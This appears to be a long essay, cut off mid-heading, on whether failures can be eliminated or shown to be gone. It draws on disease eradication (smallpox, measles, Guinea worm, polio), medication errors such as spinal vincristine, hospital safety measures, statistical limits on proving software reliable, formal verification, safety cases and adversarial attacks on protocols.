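The following August, Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease from her but survived. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct. However, a court acquitted the university of safety offences in 1979, and nobody has established the route for certain.

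The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The Birmingham outbreak had proved that a laboratory could start the disease again, but it ended with Parker's mother, so it did not contradict the declaration. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official stores, now at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia.

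The assembly has repeatedly put off destroying these last stocks. Scientists who want to keep them say they need live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. Their opponents answer that another accident could kill far more people than the research would save. Even destroying the official stocks would not guarantee extinction. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storeroom in Maryland. A few years later, Canadian researchers built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post.

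Smallpox does well on the first three of the four tests. Eradication covers natural infection anywhere in the world, and natural infection cannot happen while the remaining virus stays contained. Countries have also stopped routine vaccination, although someone must still guard the two laboratories that hold the virus. Smallpox does less well on the fourth test, because most people alive today have never had the vaccine and a deliberate release would probably do more harm now than in 1970. Several governments therefore keep emergency stocks of vaccine.

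### Measles can come back

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, but the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office, withdrew the country's measles-free status on 17 November 2026, along with that of Mexico and Bolivia. According to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026), PAHO withdraws the status when the same lineage of the virus has circulated in a country for 12 months or more. PAHO dated the US outbreak from 20 January 2025.

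This rule allows many more cases than the Dahlem definition would. CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns* explains that the United States used to report hundreds of cases in a typical year and still kept its elimination status, because many came from short outbreaks that started with a traveller. Officials were certifying that the virus could not sustain itself in the country, which is a sensible standard while other countries still have measles.

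The arithmetic of transmission explains why the status is so fragile. PAHO says that one person with measles can infect up to 18 others who have no immunity. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case leads on average to

R = 18 × (1 − p)

new ones. An outbreak dies out if R is below 1, which requires *p* to be above 94.4 per cent. PAHO asks for at least 95 per cent coverage with two doses in every community.

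A drop of less than three percentage points in vaccination coverage can make the difference between an outbreak that fades and one that grows. The Rio Times, citing CDC data, reports that coverage in American kindergartens fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–2026. If coverage were the same as immunity, R would have risen from 0.86 to 1.37. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection, about four months later, would then produce about 23 new cases at the old coverage and about 2,300 at the new. This calculation is simplified, because kindergarten pupils are only one age group, the vaccine does not protect everyone, and unvaccinated families often live near one another.

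By 12 November 2026, the CDC had confirmed 5,412 measles cases in the United States that year. The Americas had 58,213 cases and 82 deaths by 13 November, compared with 12,806 cases at the same point in 2025, according to Texas Border Business' *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (2026). The region first eliminated measles in 2016, but lost that status when the virus became established again in Venezuela and Brazil. It regained the status in 2024 and lost it again in November 2025 because of an outbreak in Canada. Canada declared the outbreak over on 19 October 2026, but still has to show 12 months without transmission.

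According to CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*, the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, responded that vaccination, not the designation, protects Americans. She is right about what protects people, and WHO told CNN in 2025 that losing the status has no formal consequences. But the loss does mean that the country's vaccination and outbreak control failed to break a chain of infection for a whole year.

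### Ten people and 683 animals

Guinea worm may become the second human disease to be eradicated. People catch the parasite by drinking water that contains its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister. If the infected person cools the blister in a pond, the worm releases new larvae there. No vaccine or drug works against it, so the campaign has relied on persuading villagers to filter their water and keep infected people away from ponds.

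This has cut human cases of Guinea worm disease from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to ten in 2025, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate* places four of them in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. The 2025 total was still the latest annual figure in November 2026, when CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress* reported it.

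Animals are now the main obstacle to eradicating Guinea worm. When the Dahlem Workshop met, specialists thought the worm depended on people. Over the next fifteen years, health workers in Chad began to find many infected dogs. The country figures for 2025 in El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) add up to 683 infected animals, slightly more than the year before. Dowdle does not consider an animal host an absolute barrier if health workers can reach it. They can tie up a village's dogs, but wild animals are much harder to control.

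According to Mediafax's *Boala viermelui de Guineea, aproape eradicată*, every country must go at least three years without an infection in people or animals before WHO can declare guinea worm eradicated. WHO has certified 200 countries, and six remain. Cameroon was certified in 2007, yet it reported 445 of the 683 infected animals. A certification can evidently become outdated when investigators find a route of infection that nobody was looking for.

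### A drug that must not reach the spine

Hospitals can't eradicate human error, but they can try to make a particular error impossible. For almost 60 years, they have tried to stop doctors from injecting vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, into the fluid around the spinal cord. Patients with leukaemia often need a second drug, such as methotrexate, injected there, and a doctor can pick up the wrong syringe. Vincristine in the spinal fluid destroys nerve tissue, and the patient almost always dies over days or weeks. No treatment can reverse the damage.

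The first known case was in 1968, according to *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities*. By 2020 the ISMP, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, knew of more than 140 deaths. The measures against the error are a good test of the ranked lists, because hospitals have tried nearly every level:

| Measure | What has to go right | What happened afterwards |
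|---|---|---|
| Warnings on labels and wrappers | The doctor sees the warning and acts on it | Deaths continued |
| Registers of trained staff, with the two drugs given at different times and places | Staff follow the rules | No reported UK case between 2001 and 2014 |
| Diluting the drug in a larger syringe | The doctor notices that the syringe is too big | A Spanish patient received it from a 20 ml syringe in 2005 |
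| Supplying the drug in a small infusion bag | The pharmacy uses a bag | No case reported with a bag by 2020 |
| Spinal equipment that does not fit intravenous equipment | The right drug is in the spinal syringe | Too few years of full use to judge |

Warnings were the least effective measure. The US Food and Drug Administration twice strengthened the label's wording before it turned to the syringe itself (FDA, 2021). One reason the warnings failed is that they may stay on the vial when a pharmacist draws the drug into a syringe, as the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits American hospitals, points out.

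Britain's experience is a reason not to trust the ranking completely. On 4 January 2001, doctors at a hospital in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of a teenager, who died four weeks later. Toft (2001), in *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, traced a long series of errors and made 48 recommendations. The government then restricted spinal chemotherapy to registered, trained staff and required hospitals to keep the two drugs apart. Most of these measures were procedures, which rank near the bottom of the lists, and British hospitals did not get national instructions to use bags until 2008.

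Those seven years without a case are unlikely to be luck. A government report in 2000 counted at least 13 patients killed or paralysed by wrong spinal injections of any drug since 1985. At that rate, there would have been about six more cases by 2008. If such errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁶, or about one in 400. The rate before 2001 is only approximate, and the publicity about Nottingham must also have made doctors careful, but strict procedures still seem to have worked.

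They did so with a thin margin. Franklin, Panesar and Vincent (2014), in *Identifying systems failures in the pathway to a catastrophic event*, searched nine million incident reports from England and Wales for lapses involving these drugs. They found 38 relevant reports. None involved harm, but staff had failed to keep the drugs to separate times in 16 cases and to separate places in eight. In each of these cases, the patient depended on some other precaution.

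### Bags and fittings

A bag works better than a warning because it changes what the doctor has to do. It holds about 50 ml, far more than anyone would inject into a spine, and it hangs from a stand and drips through a tube. Where spinal needles have the same fitting as intravenous tubing, someone could still connect the bag to the needle, but that would take several strange steps, any of which should make the doctor stop. *Safe vincristine handling*, from NCCN, an alliance of American cancer centres, slightly overstates the protection when it says that the bag makes the error impossible.

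The clean record of bags is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many patients received the drug from one. *NCCN Campaign May Prevent Fatal Medication Errors by Targeting Vincristine Preparation*, in The Oncology Nurse, puts the known deaths at about 125, and the total later rose to more than 140. Suppose 15 errors happened in between and bags were no safer than syringes. If half of all doses came in bags, the chance that all 15 errors would involve syringes is 1 in 33,000. If only a tenth did, the chance is about 1 in 5. In an ISMP survey, only half of hospitals had a policy of using bags throughout. Worldwide use is probably lower, so the mechanism is better evidence that bags are safer than the clean record is.

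American manufacturers finished changing their instructions in April 2022, more than 20 years after ISMP first recommended bags. In *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, Noble and Donaldson (2010) blame such delays partly on the failure to share known solutions between countries.

Incompatible fittings have taken even longer. A hospital in Adelaide had a prototype by 2002, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. The international standard for a spinal fitting that won't connect to intravenous equipment dates from 2016, and the health service in England told its hospitals to finish switching by January 2025. Such a fitting is a true forcing function, like the wide diesel nozzle, and works even if the doctor isn't alert. But if a pharmacist fills a spinal syringe with vincristine, the syringe will still fit the spinal needle.

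The error still happens. At a children's hospital in Saitama, Japan, five leukaemia patients developed neurological symptoms after spinal injections, and one of them died. Saitama Shimbun's *埼玉県立小児医療センター、髄腔内注射再開へ* (2026) reports that the hospital found vincristine in the spinal fluid of three of the five. The hospital largely stopped spinal injections in November 2025 and planned to resume them in July 2026 with new precautions, including double checks.

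### What hospital reviews recommend

A double check is near the bottom of the ranking that many hospitals use after a serious incident. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this "action hierarchy", and the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, published a widely used version in 2015. It has three levels:

- Stronger actions include forcing functions, changes to the building, simpler processes and standard equipment.
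- Intermediate actions include checklists, extra staff, software changes and training in simulators.
- Weaker actions include double checks, warnings, new policies and ordinary training.

The foundation asks each review team to recommend at least one stronger or intermediate action.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 reviews from eight years at one American academic medical institution. Only 106 of the reviews proposed any solutions, 731 in total. The most common were training (20 per cent), process changes (19.6 per cent) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2 per cent). Several types of event happened again during the eight years, although the hospital had already reviewed earlier cases.

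This is good evidence that review teams often choose weak measures, but much poorer evidence that stronger measures would have prevented the repeats, because Kellogg and colleagues did not compare what happened after strong and weak measures. Their event types were also broad. A sponge and a broken needle tip left in a patient are both objects left behind, but one change might not prevent both.

Choosing training is understandable because a review team can arrange it in a week, whereas a new fitting needs a manufacturer, an international standard and a budget. Hospitals could not have redesigned the spinal needle on their own. A team can therefore do everything in its power, and the next doctor could still make the same mistake.

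### How much did the checklist do?

One of the best-known successes in hospital safety used no forcing function. Patients in intensive care often have a central line, a tube into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. In 2004, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues began the Keystone project with intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff agreed to wash their hands, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient fully, avoid inserting lines in the groin where possible, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. They used a checklist, kept the equipment on one trolley, and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step.

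Pronovost and colleagues published the results in 2006, with data from 103 units and 375,757 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days before the project to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero.

The zero is easy to misread. A unit with 500 catheter-days in a quarter and a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 would average 0.7 infections a quarter and have about a 50 per cent chance of recording none. Half of the units could therefore report zero in any quarter even though all of them still had the problem. The average is a better guide, and its fall of more than 80 per cent is impressive.

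But Keystone had no comparison group, so the rate might have fallen anyway. The Matching Michigan programme tested the approach in England between 2009 and 2011. Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 on 215 intensive care units, which joined in stages so that the later ones could serve as a comparison. In adult units the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000, but it did not fall any faster after staff were trained. Infections that patients already had when they arrived in intensive care also fell, and the programme could hardly have caused that. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend.

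This doesn't prove that Keystone failed, because the comparison units may have been using the same methods. English hospitals had been campaigning against infections for years, and many doctors had read about Michigan before their unit joined. Both studies are consistent with the measures themselves working, but their results differ on how much a formal programme adds.

The gains did not fully hold during the pandemic. According to the CDC, central-line infections in American hospitals were 24 per cent higher in 2020 than in 2019, after allowing for the number expected, and rose another 7 per cent in 2021. They fell by 9 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023, which brought them roughly back to the 2019 level. The pandemic had left nurses with more patients, sicker patients and less time to care for each line. The checklist works only while staff keep following every step, so the protection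 weakened when they were exhausted, much as measles returned when vaccination rates fell.

### "Never events"

The National Health Service (NHS) in England keeps a list of "never events", incidents that should never happen. Its 2018 definition covers incidents that are wholly preventable because national guidance provides "strong systemic protective barriers" that hospitals should already have in place. The list includes operations on the wrong part of the body, objects left inside patients, and drugs given by the wrong route. ISMP Canada (2015) puts spinal vincristine first among its never events involving medicines.

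The NHS's provisional counts are a long way from never:

| Year to 31 March | Never events reported |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 496 |
| 2020 | 472 |
| 2021 | 364 |
| 2022 | 407 |
| 2023 | 384 |
| 2024 | 370 |

The drop in 2021 was probably due largely to the pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations. The NHS also removed wrong-tooth extractions from the list that year, so the later totals cover slightly less. Without the number of operations and a constant list, the table can't show whether hospitals became safer.

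Some of the barriers are strong. Hospitals for people with mental illness fit shower rails that collapse under a person's weight, which protects even a patient who is looking for a way to hang themselves. Window restrictors work in a similar way. Other barriers are much weaker. To avoid operating on the wrong knee, surgeons mark the skin, and the team pauses to confirm the site before the first cut. These precautions help, but they depend on busy people paying attention.

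In January 2021, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which then investigated accidents in the English health service, reported that several kinds of never event it had studied had no strong systemic barrier, so they did not meet the NHS's definition of a never event. They included wrong-site surgery, the most common never event. The branch recommended removing such events from the list and commissioning work to find barriers where they might be possible.

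One argument for keeping these events on the list is that hospitals must report and investigate never events, and managers may pay less attention to wrong-site surgery if it loses the label. But when a surgeon makes this mistake, the label also implies that a barrier existed and that someone must have ignored it. If the barrier was only a checklist, the investigation is likely to end with a reminder to use it. In 2024, NHS England asked staff and patients whether it should keep the system as it was, shorten the list, change the definition or abandon the category.

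## How could anyone know that a class of failure is gone?

A surgical clinic has operated on 300 knees and never on the wrong one. The mistake may still be possible there, because a clinic where it is merely rare could easily have the same record. A clean record can only put an upper limit on how common a failure is likely to be. To claim more than that, someone has to know something about how the failure arises.

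### The rule of three

If each operation independently has a chance p of being on the wrong knee, the chance of n correct operations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make 300 correct operations in a row even less likely, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate after such a record.

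The general version follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same and that someone would have noticed any failure.

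The rule also shows how much testing a claim requires. Here it is for the four limits that aviation regulators set for equipment failures:

| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Testing one copy | Testing 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
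| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the last of these tests would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

### Why testing can't show that software is ultra-reliable

For pumps and valves, manufacturers can multiply the failure rates of independent parts to estimate how often they will all fail together. This doesn't work for copies of the same software, because software fails from design mistakes rather than wear. Every copy contains the same mistakes, so a second copy is no use as a spare.

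In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the consequences for flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times as strict as the last row of the table. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

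Testing is much more practical for software that seldom has to act. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. A flight-control computer lacks this advantage because it handles ten or more inputs a second.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the tests by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs had been removed. But finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because testing finds the common bugs early and leaves the rarest.

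Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the plausible reason that some inputs are difficult and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

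Ruling out such joint failures would take as long a test as the one the engineers were trying to avoid. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century would probably not produce any joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli write that in such experiments "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

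Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after software has run for t hours without a failure. They calculated that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance of another t failure-free hours is only 50 per cent. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. They concluded that a manufacturer could build software that met such a target and not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

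Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They held to their earlier message but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit, as some readers had thought they did. Faster computers allow far more simulated testing than in 1993, so the main doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers can detect a wrong one.

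Regulators differ on whether to ask for statistical evidence about design faults in software. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation regulators don't ask for it and instead require manufacturers to follow strict development practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good development practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. It can do so partly because its reliability targets for individual systems are lower. In 1993, British guidelines didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Under the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 failure-free demands to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

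### Starting from what engineers already know

Most assessors start with some opinion of the software, because they know who wrote it, how simple it is and how thoroughly others have checked it. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify such detailed figures.

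Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then calculates the worst prediction consistent with them. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start with the probability P that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If it does contain one, let x be the chance that it gets through a year without failing. After one clean year, the chance of another is

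(P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The assessor doesn't know x but can use the value that gives the worst result. That value lies between the extremes, because faulty software would almost certainly have failed already if x were close to 0, and will probably survive the second year too if x is close to 1. With P at 50 per cent, the chance of a second clean year is at least 83 per cent, and with P at 90 per cent it is at least 97 per cent. For predictions further ahead, these minimums fall towards P.

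The method depends heavily on P, and one source of evidence for P is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini used a formula that gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that a method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts, for an observer with no earlier opinion. Eight successes would justify 90 per cent. But the next product has to be similar to the previous eight, and nobody can be certain that those were free of faults. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether certification standards work by justifying confidence that no faults remain.

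This kind of evidence can reduce the test driving needed to show that a self-driving car is safe. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its car is no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. According to Bishop and colleagues, this falls to 69 million if the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than required. That is a very strong belief about a new car, and 69 million miles is still a lot of driving.

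Bishop and colleagues therefore suggest claiming only that a small fleet will probably get through a limited period without an accident. If it does, the company can justify a somewhat larger fleet or a longer period. This is a sensible way to introduce a technology whose safety nobody can establish in advance, although it leaves some of the risk with the people who share the road with the first cars.

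Doubts about the safety argument itself can outweigh everything else. In a June 2025 talk, Strigini (2025) considered a claim that a system has a mishap in one mission out of 10 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 100, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand, almost all of it from the doubt. The worry is realistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments that went badly wrong.

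A starting belief that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another, and even slight dependence between trials can change the answer considerably (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). A car's safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if the log doesn't distinguish these two failures, an assessor who tries to be careful can still be dangerously optimistic.

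### How health officials certify that polio is gone

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with polio, because most people who catch the virus never know it. About 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis. If 1,000 people are infected, the chance that none is paralysed is (1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so a large outbreak is very unlikely to stay hidden. But by the rule of three, a country with no paralysed patients could still have had up to about 600 infections (3 × 200) at the 95 per cent confidence level.

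The calculation assumes that infections are independent, that doctors recognise every case of paralysis, and that 1 in 200 infections causes paralysis. That ratio is roughly right for type 1 poliovirus in unvaccinated people. For type 2 it is closer to 1 in 2,000, so 1,000 infections would produce no paralysis about 61 per cent of the time. Vaccination can lower the ratio further, because the injected vaccine protects people from paralysis but doesn't reliably stop the virus from multiplying in the gut. In 2013 Israeli scientists found wild poliovirus in sewage, and it kept circulating for months without paralysing anyone.

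Certification therefore requires more than an absence of patients. The Global Commission for the Certification of the Eradication of Poliomyelitis, an expert panel that WHO set up in 1995, has traditionally required every country in a region to go at least three years without a case of wild polio. During that time, each country also has to prove that it would have found one. These are the main standards:

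- Health workers find at least one case a year of sudden limp paralysis from causes other than polio for every 100,000 children under 15.
- They collect two good stool samples from at least 80 per cent of the patients with such paralysis.
- A laboratory accredited by WHO tests the samples.

The requirement to find other kinds of paralysis tests whether the search for polio is working. In every country, some children become paralysed for other reasons, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome. A country with 10 million children should find at least 100 such cases a year. If it reports only ten, its doctors are missing most cases of paralysis, and the absence of polio from their reports is weak evidence that the country is free of it.

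A country can still report no cases of a disease while it spreads in a district where nobody is checking for it. WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, after more than a year without a case. In August 2016 the country reported children paralysed by polio in Borno, a state where an insurgency had kept health workers out of many villages. Genetic analysis indicated that the virus had been circulating there undetected for about five years.

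The global polio certification commission certified wild poliovirus type 2 as eradicated in 2015 and type 3 in 2019, but has not certified type 1. The evidence for types 2 and 3 is strong because many countries searched for years with a method that kept finding paralysis from other causes, which showed that the search was working. Few software companies have similar evidence that their search for bugs works, though some plant errors in a program to see whether their tests catch them.

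### What a proof adds

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think of. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem.

The best-known later attempt is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of the system and controls what each program may do with the computer's memory and hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a precise specification of the kernel's behaviour and a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code can do only what the specification allows. A computer checked every step of the proof. So the C code can't write past the end of a buffer or use an invalid address, whatever a program asks the kernel to do.

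Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. This shows that ordinary testing can miss many defects, even in a small program written by experts. But the project took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse, and few companies would pay that much for so little code.

The 2009 seL4 theorem assumed that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Colleagues of the seL4 team later removed the assumption about the compiler by extending the proof to the compiled program on some processors. A specification can also allow something that its writers would not have wanted. The team reduced this risk by proving further theorems about the specification, including one showing that a program can't change another's data without permission.

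A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and a bug in the compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed a C compiler called CompCert. Leroy proved that if a C program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the resulting assembly code behaves as the C program should.

Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this by generating random programs and comparing how different compilers translated them. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tried. In CompCert, they found errors in a part that reads C code and prepares it for translation, which Leroy's team had not verified at the time. They also found that the team's description of one processor had left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert produced instructions that the next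 tool in the chain rejected. After the developers corrected these problems, Yang and colleagues found no further wrong translations in about six years of processor time. That result alone only puts an upper bound on how often CompCert mistranslates random programs, but the proof gives a reason to expect correct translations of programs nobody tried.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

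This is some of the evidence that Littlewood and Strigini asked for in 2011, when they complained that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Three research prototypes are too few to give a rate, but given where the bugs were found, an engineer with a limited budget for testing a verified system should probably spend most of it where verified code meets ordinary code.

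Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, undermined an assumption about hardware. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast local memory. An attacker can recover secrets from those traces by timing later operations. The seL4 theorems remained true because they expressly excluded leaks through timing, but a customer who took "verified" to mean that secrets could not leak would have been wrong.

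By the four tests, seL4's proof rules out any behaviour that departs from the specification, provided its assumptions hold. No input can cause such behaviour while they do, so an adversary has to make one of the assumptions false. The protection needs no upkeep unless the code changes, but each change requires more proof. The approach works only where someone can write down exactly what the software should do. Nobody has a complete specification of what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, for example, although researchers have proved limited bounds on how far small changes to an image can affect a classifier.

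### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Tests, proofs and service records each support only part of a claim that a system is safe. Engineers try to combine them in a safety case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. The owner of the workshop with the solvent tub, for example, might claim that no solvent fire can start there. The evidence would be purchase records and an inspection of the cupboards, and the argument would be that a solvent fire can't start without solvent. A reader can then object to a particular step, for instance by asking whether anyone checked the van for solvent.

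A safety case can fail badly if the people writing it already believe its conclusion. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as adviser.

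In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and had not made this clear to its customer. The safety case listed a fire from the hot duct as improbable, although a careful study could have revealed the danger.

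The rule of three shows that those 30 years were weak evidence of safety. If the fleet had flown 400,000 hours without such a fire, the upper bound on the rate would be one fire in about 133,000 hours, which is 7,500 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure in a civil airliner. A serious danger could still have existed despite that record, and the safety case was meant to look for one.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the aircraft write more of them, and calling them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Leveson has warned of the same bias in safety cases generally, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Changing the name seems a weak remedy. Paying an independent team to look for hazards the writers missed would probably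 do more.

### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that the problem is worse in computer security. A successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. If nobody has broken into a system, it may be secure, or the right attacker may not have tried yet.

Herley also argues, more surprisingly, that no observation can show a security precaution to be unnecessary. Suppose an expert says that a website can be secure only if its users change their passwords every three months. To refute this, someone would need to find a website that is secure without the rule, but no one can observe that a website is secure. Because any new attack can justify adding another precaution, the list keeps growing and takes up more of users' time.

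A company could instead make a claim about how often break-ins happen. It could compare break-ins among users who have to change their passwords and users who don't, and the result could count against the rule. The comparison would show whether the rule reduces the risk from current attackers, which is often what the company needs to know, but it could not show that a class of attack had become impossible.

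Proofs provide a better answer for some classes. The seL4 theorem covers every possible input and was proved by deduction, so it doesn't depend on how many attackers have tried and failed. Someone who accepts the theorem and its assumptions also has a good reason to take a precaution off Herley's list. A stack canary, for instance, adds nothing in code where a buffer overrun is impossible.

But engineers can't prove that a processor behaves as their model of it does. They can only test it, and for many years no test they thought of revealed Spectre. Herley's argument therefore still applies to the assumptions of a proof. The proof still leaves less to check, because engineers can examine a short, explicit list of assumptions more thoroughly than everything an attacker might try. Observation can also refute an assumption, and engineers then know which theorems no longer apply to the system.

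## What changes when someone is trying to cause the failure?

One of a house's 300 windows is unlatched. A gust of wind that pushes on a single window at random has a 1 in 300 chance of blowing it open, but a burglar who tries every window gets in every time.

The average failure rate measures the risk from chance failures, but the risk from an adversary depends on whether any input makes the system fail and how hard it is to find one. Suppose a program reads a million messages a day and mishandles one possible message in a billion. If the messages arrive at random, it will fail about once in 1,000 days. Someone who finds a message it mishandles can make it fail every day by sending that message.

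In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe an engineer's job against an attacker as programming a computer that gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They were writing about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to verify each other's identity. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding mistakes in well-known ones years after publication.

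Needham had designed one of them with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice sends Bob a random number, encrypted so that only he can read it. He returns it with a number of his own, encrypted so that only she can read them, and she sends his number back. In 1995 Gavin Lowe, a British computer scientist, found that this fails if Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest user, Charlie. Charlie re-encrypts her first message and sends it to Bob. He can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's own reply, decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Charlie. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice. No random fault in a network would produce this sequence. Bob can prevent it by including his name in his reply.

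Paulson (2022) reports in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham was annoyed to hear this called a flaw. He and Schroeder had assumed an intruder who could read, alter and replay every message on the network, which they called the only safe view. But they had not assumed that the intruder was also a legitimate user. A security claim therefore has to specify what the adversary can do, just as a proof has to specify its assumptions about the hardware.

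### A hundred attempts at one per cent

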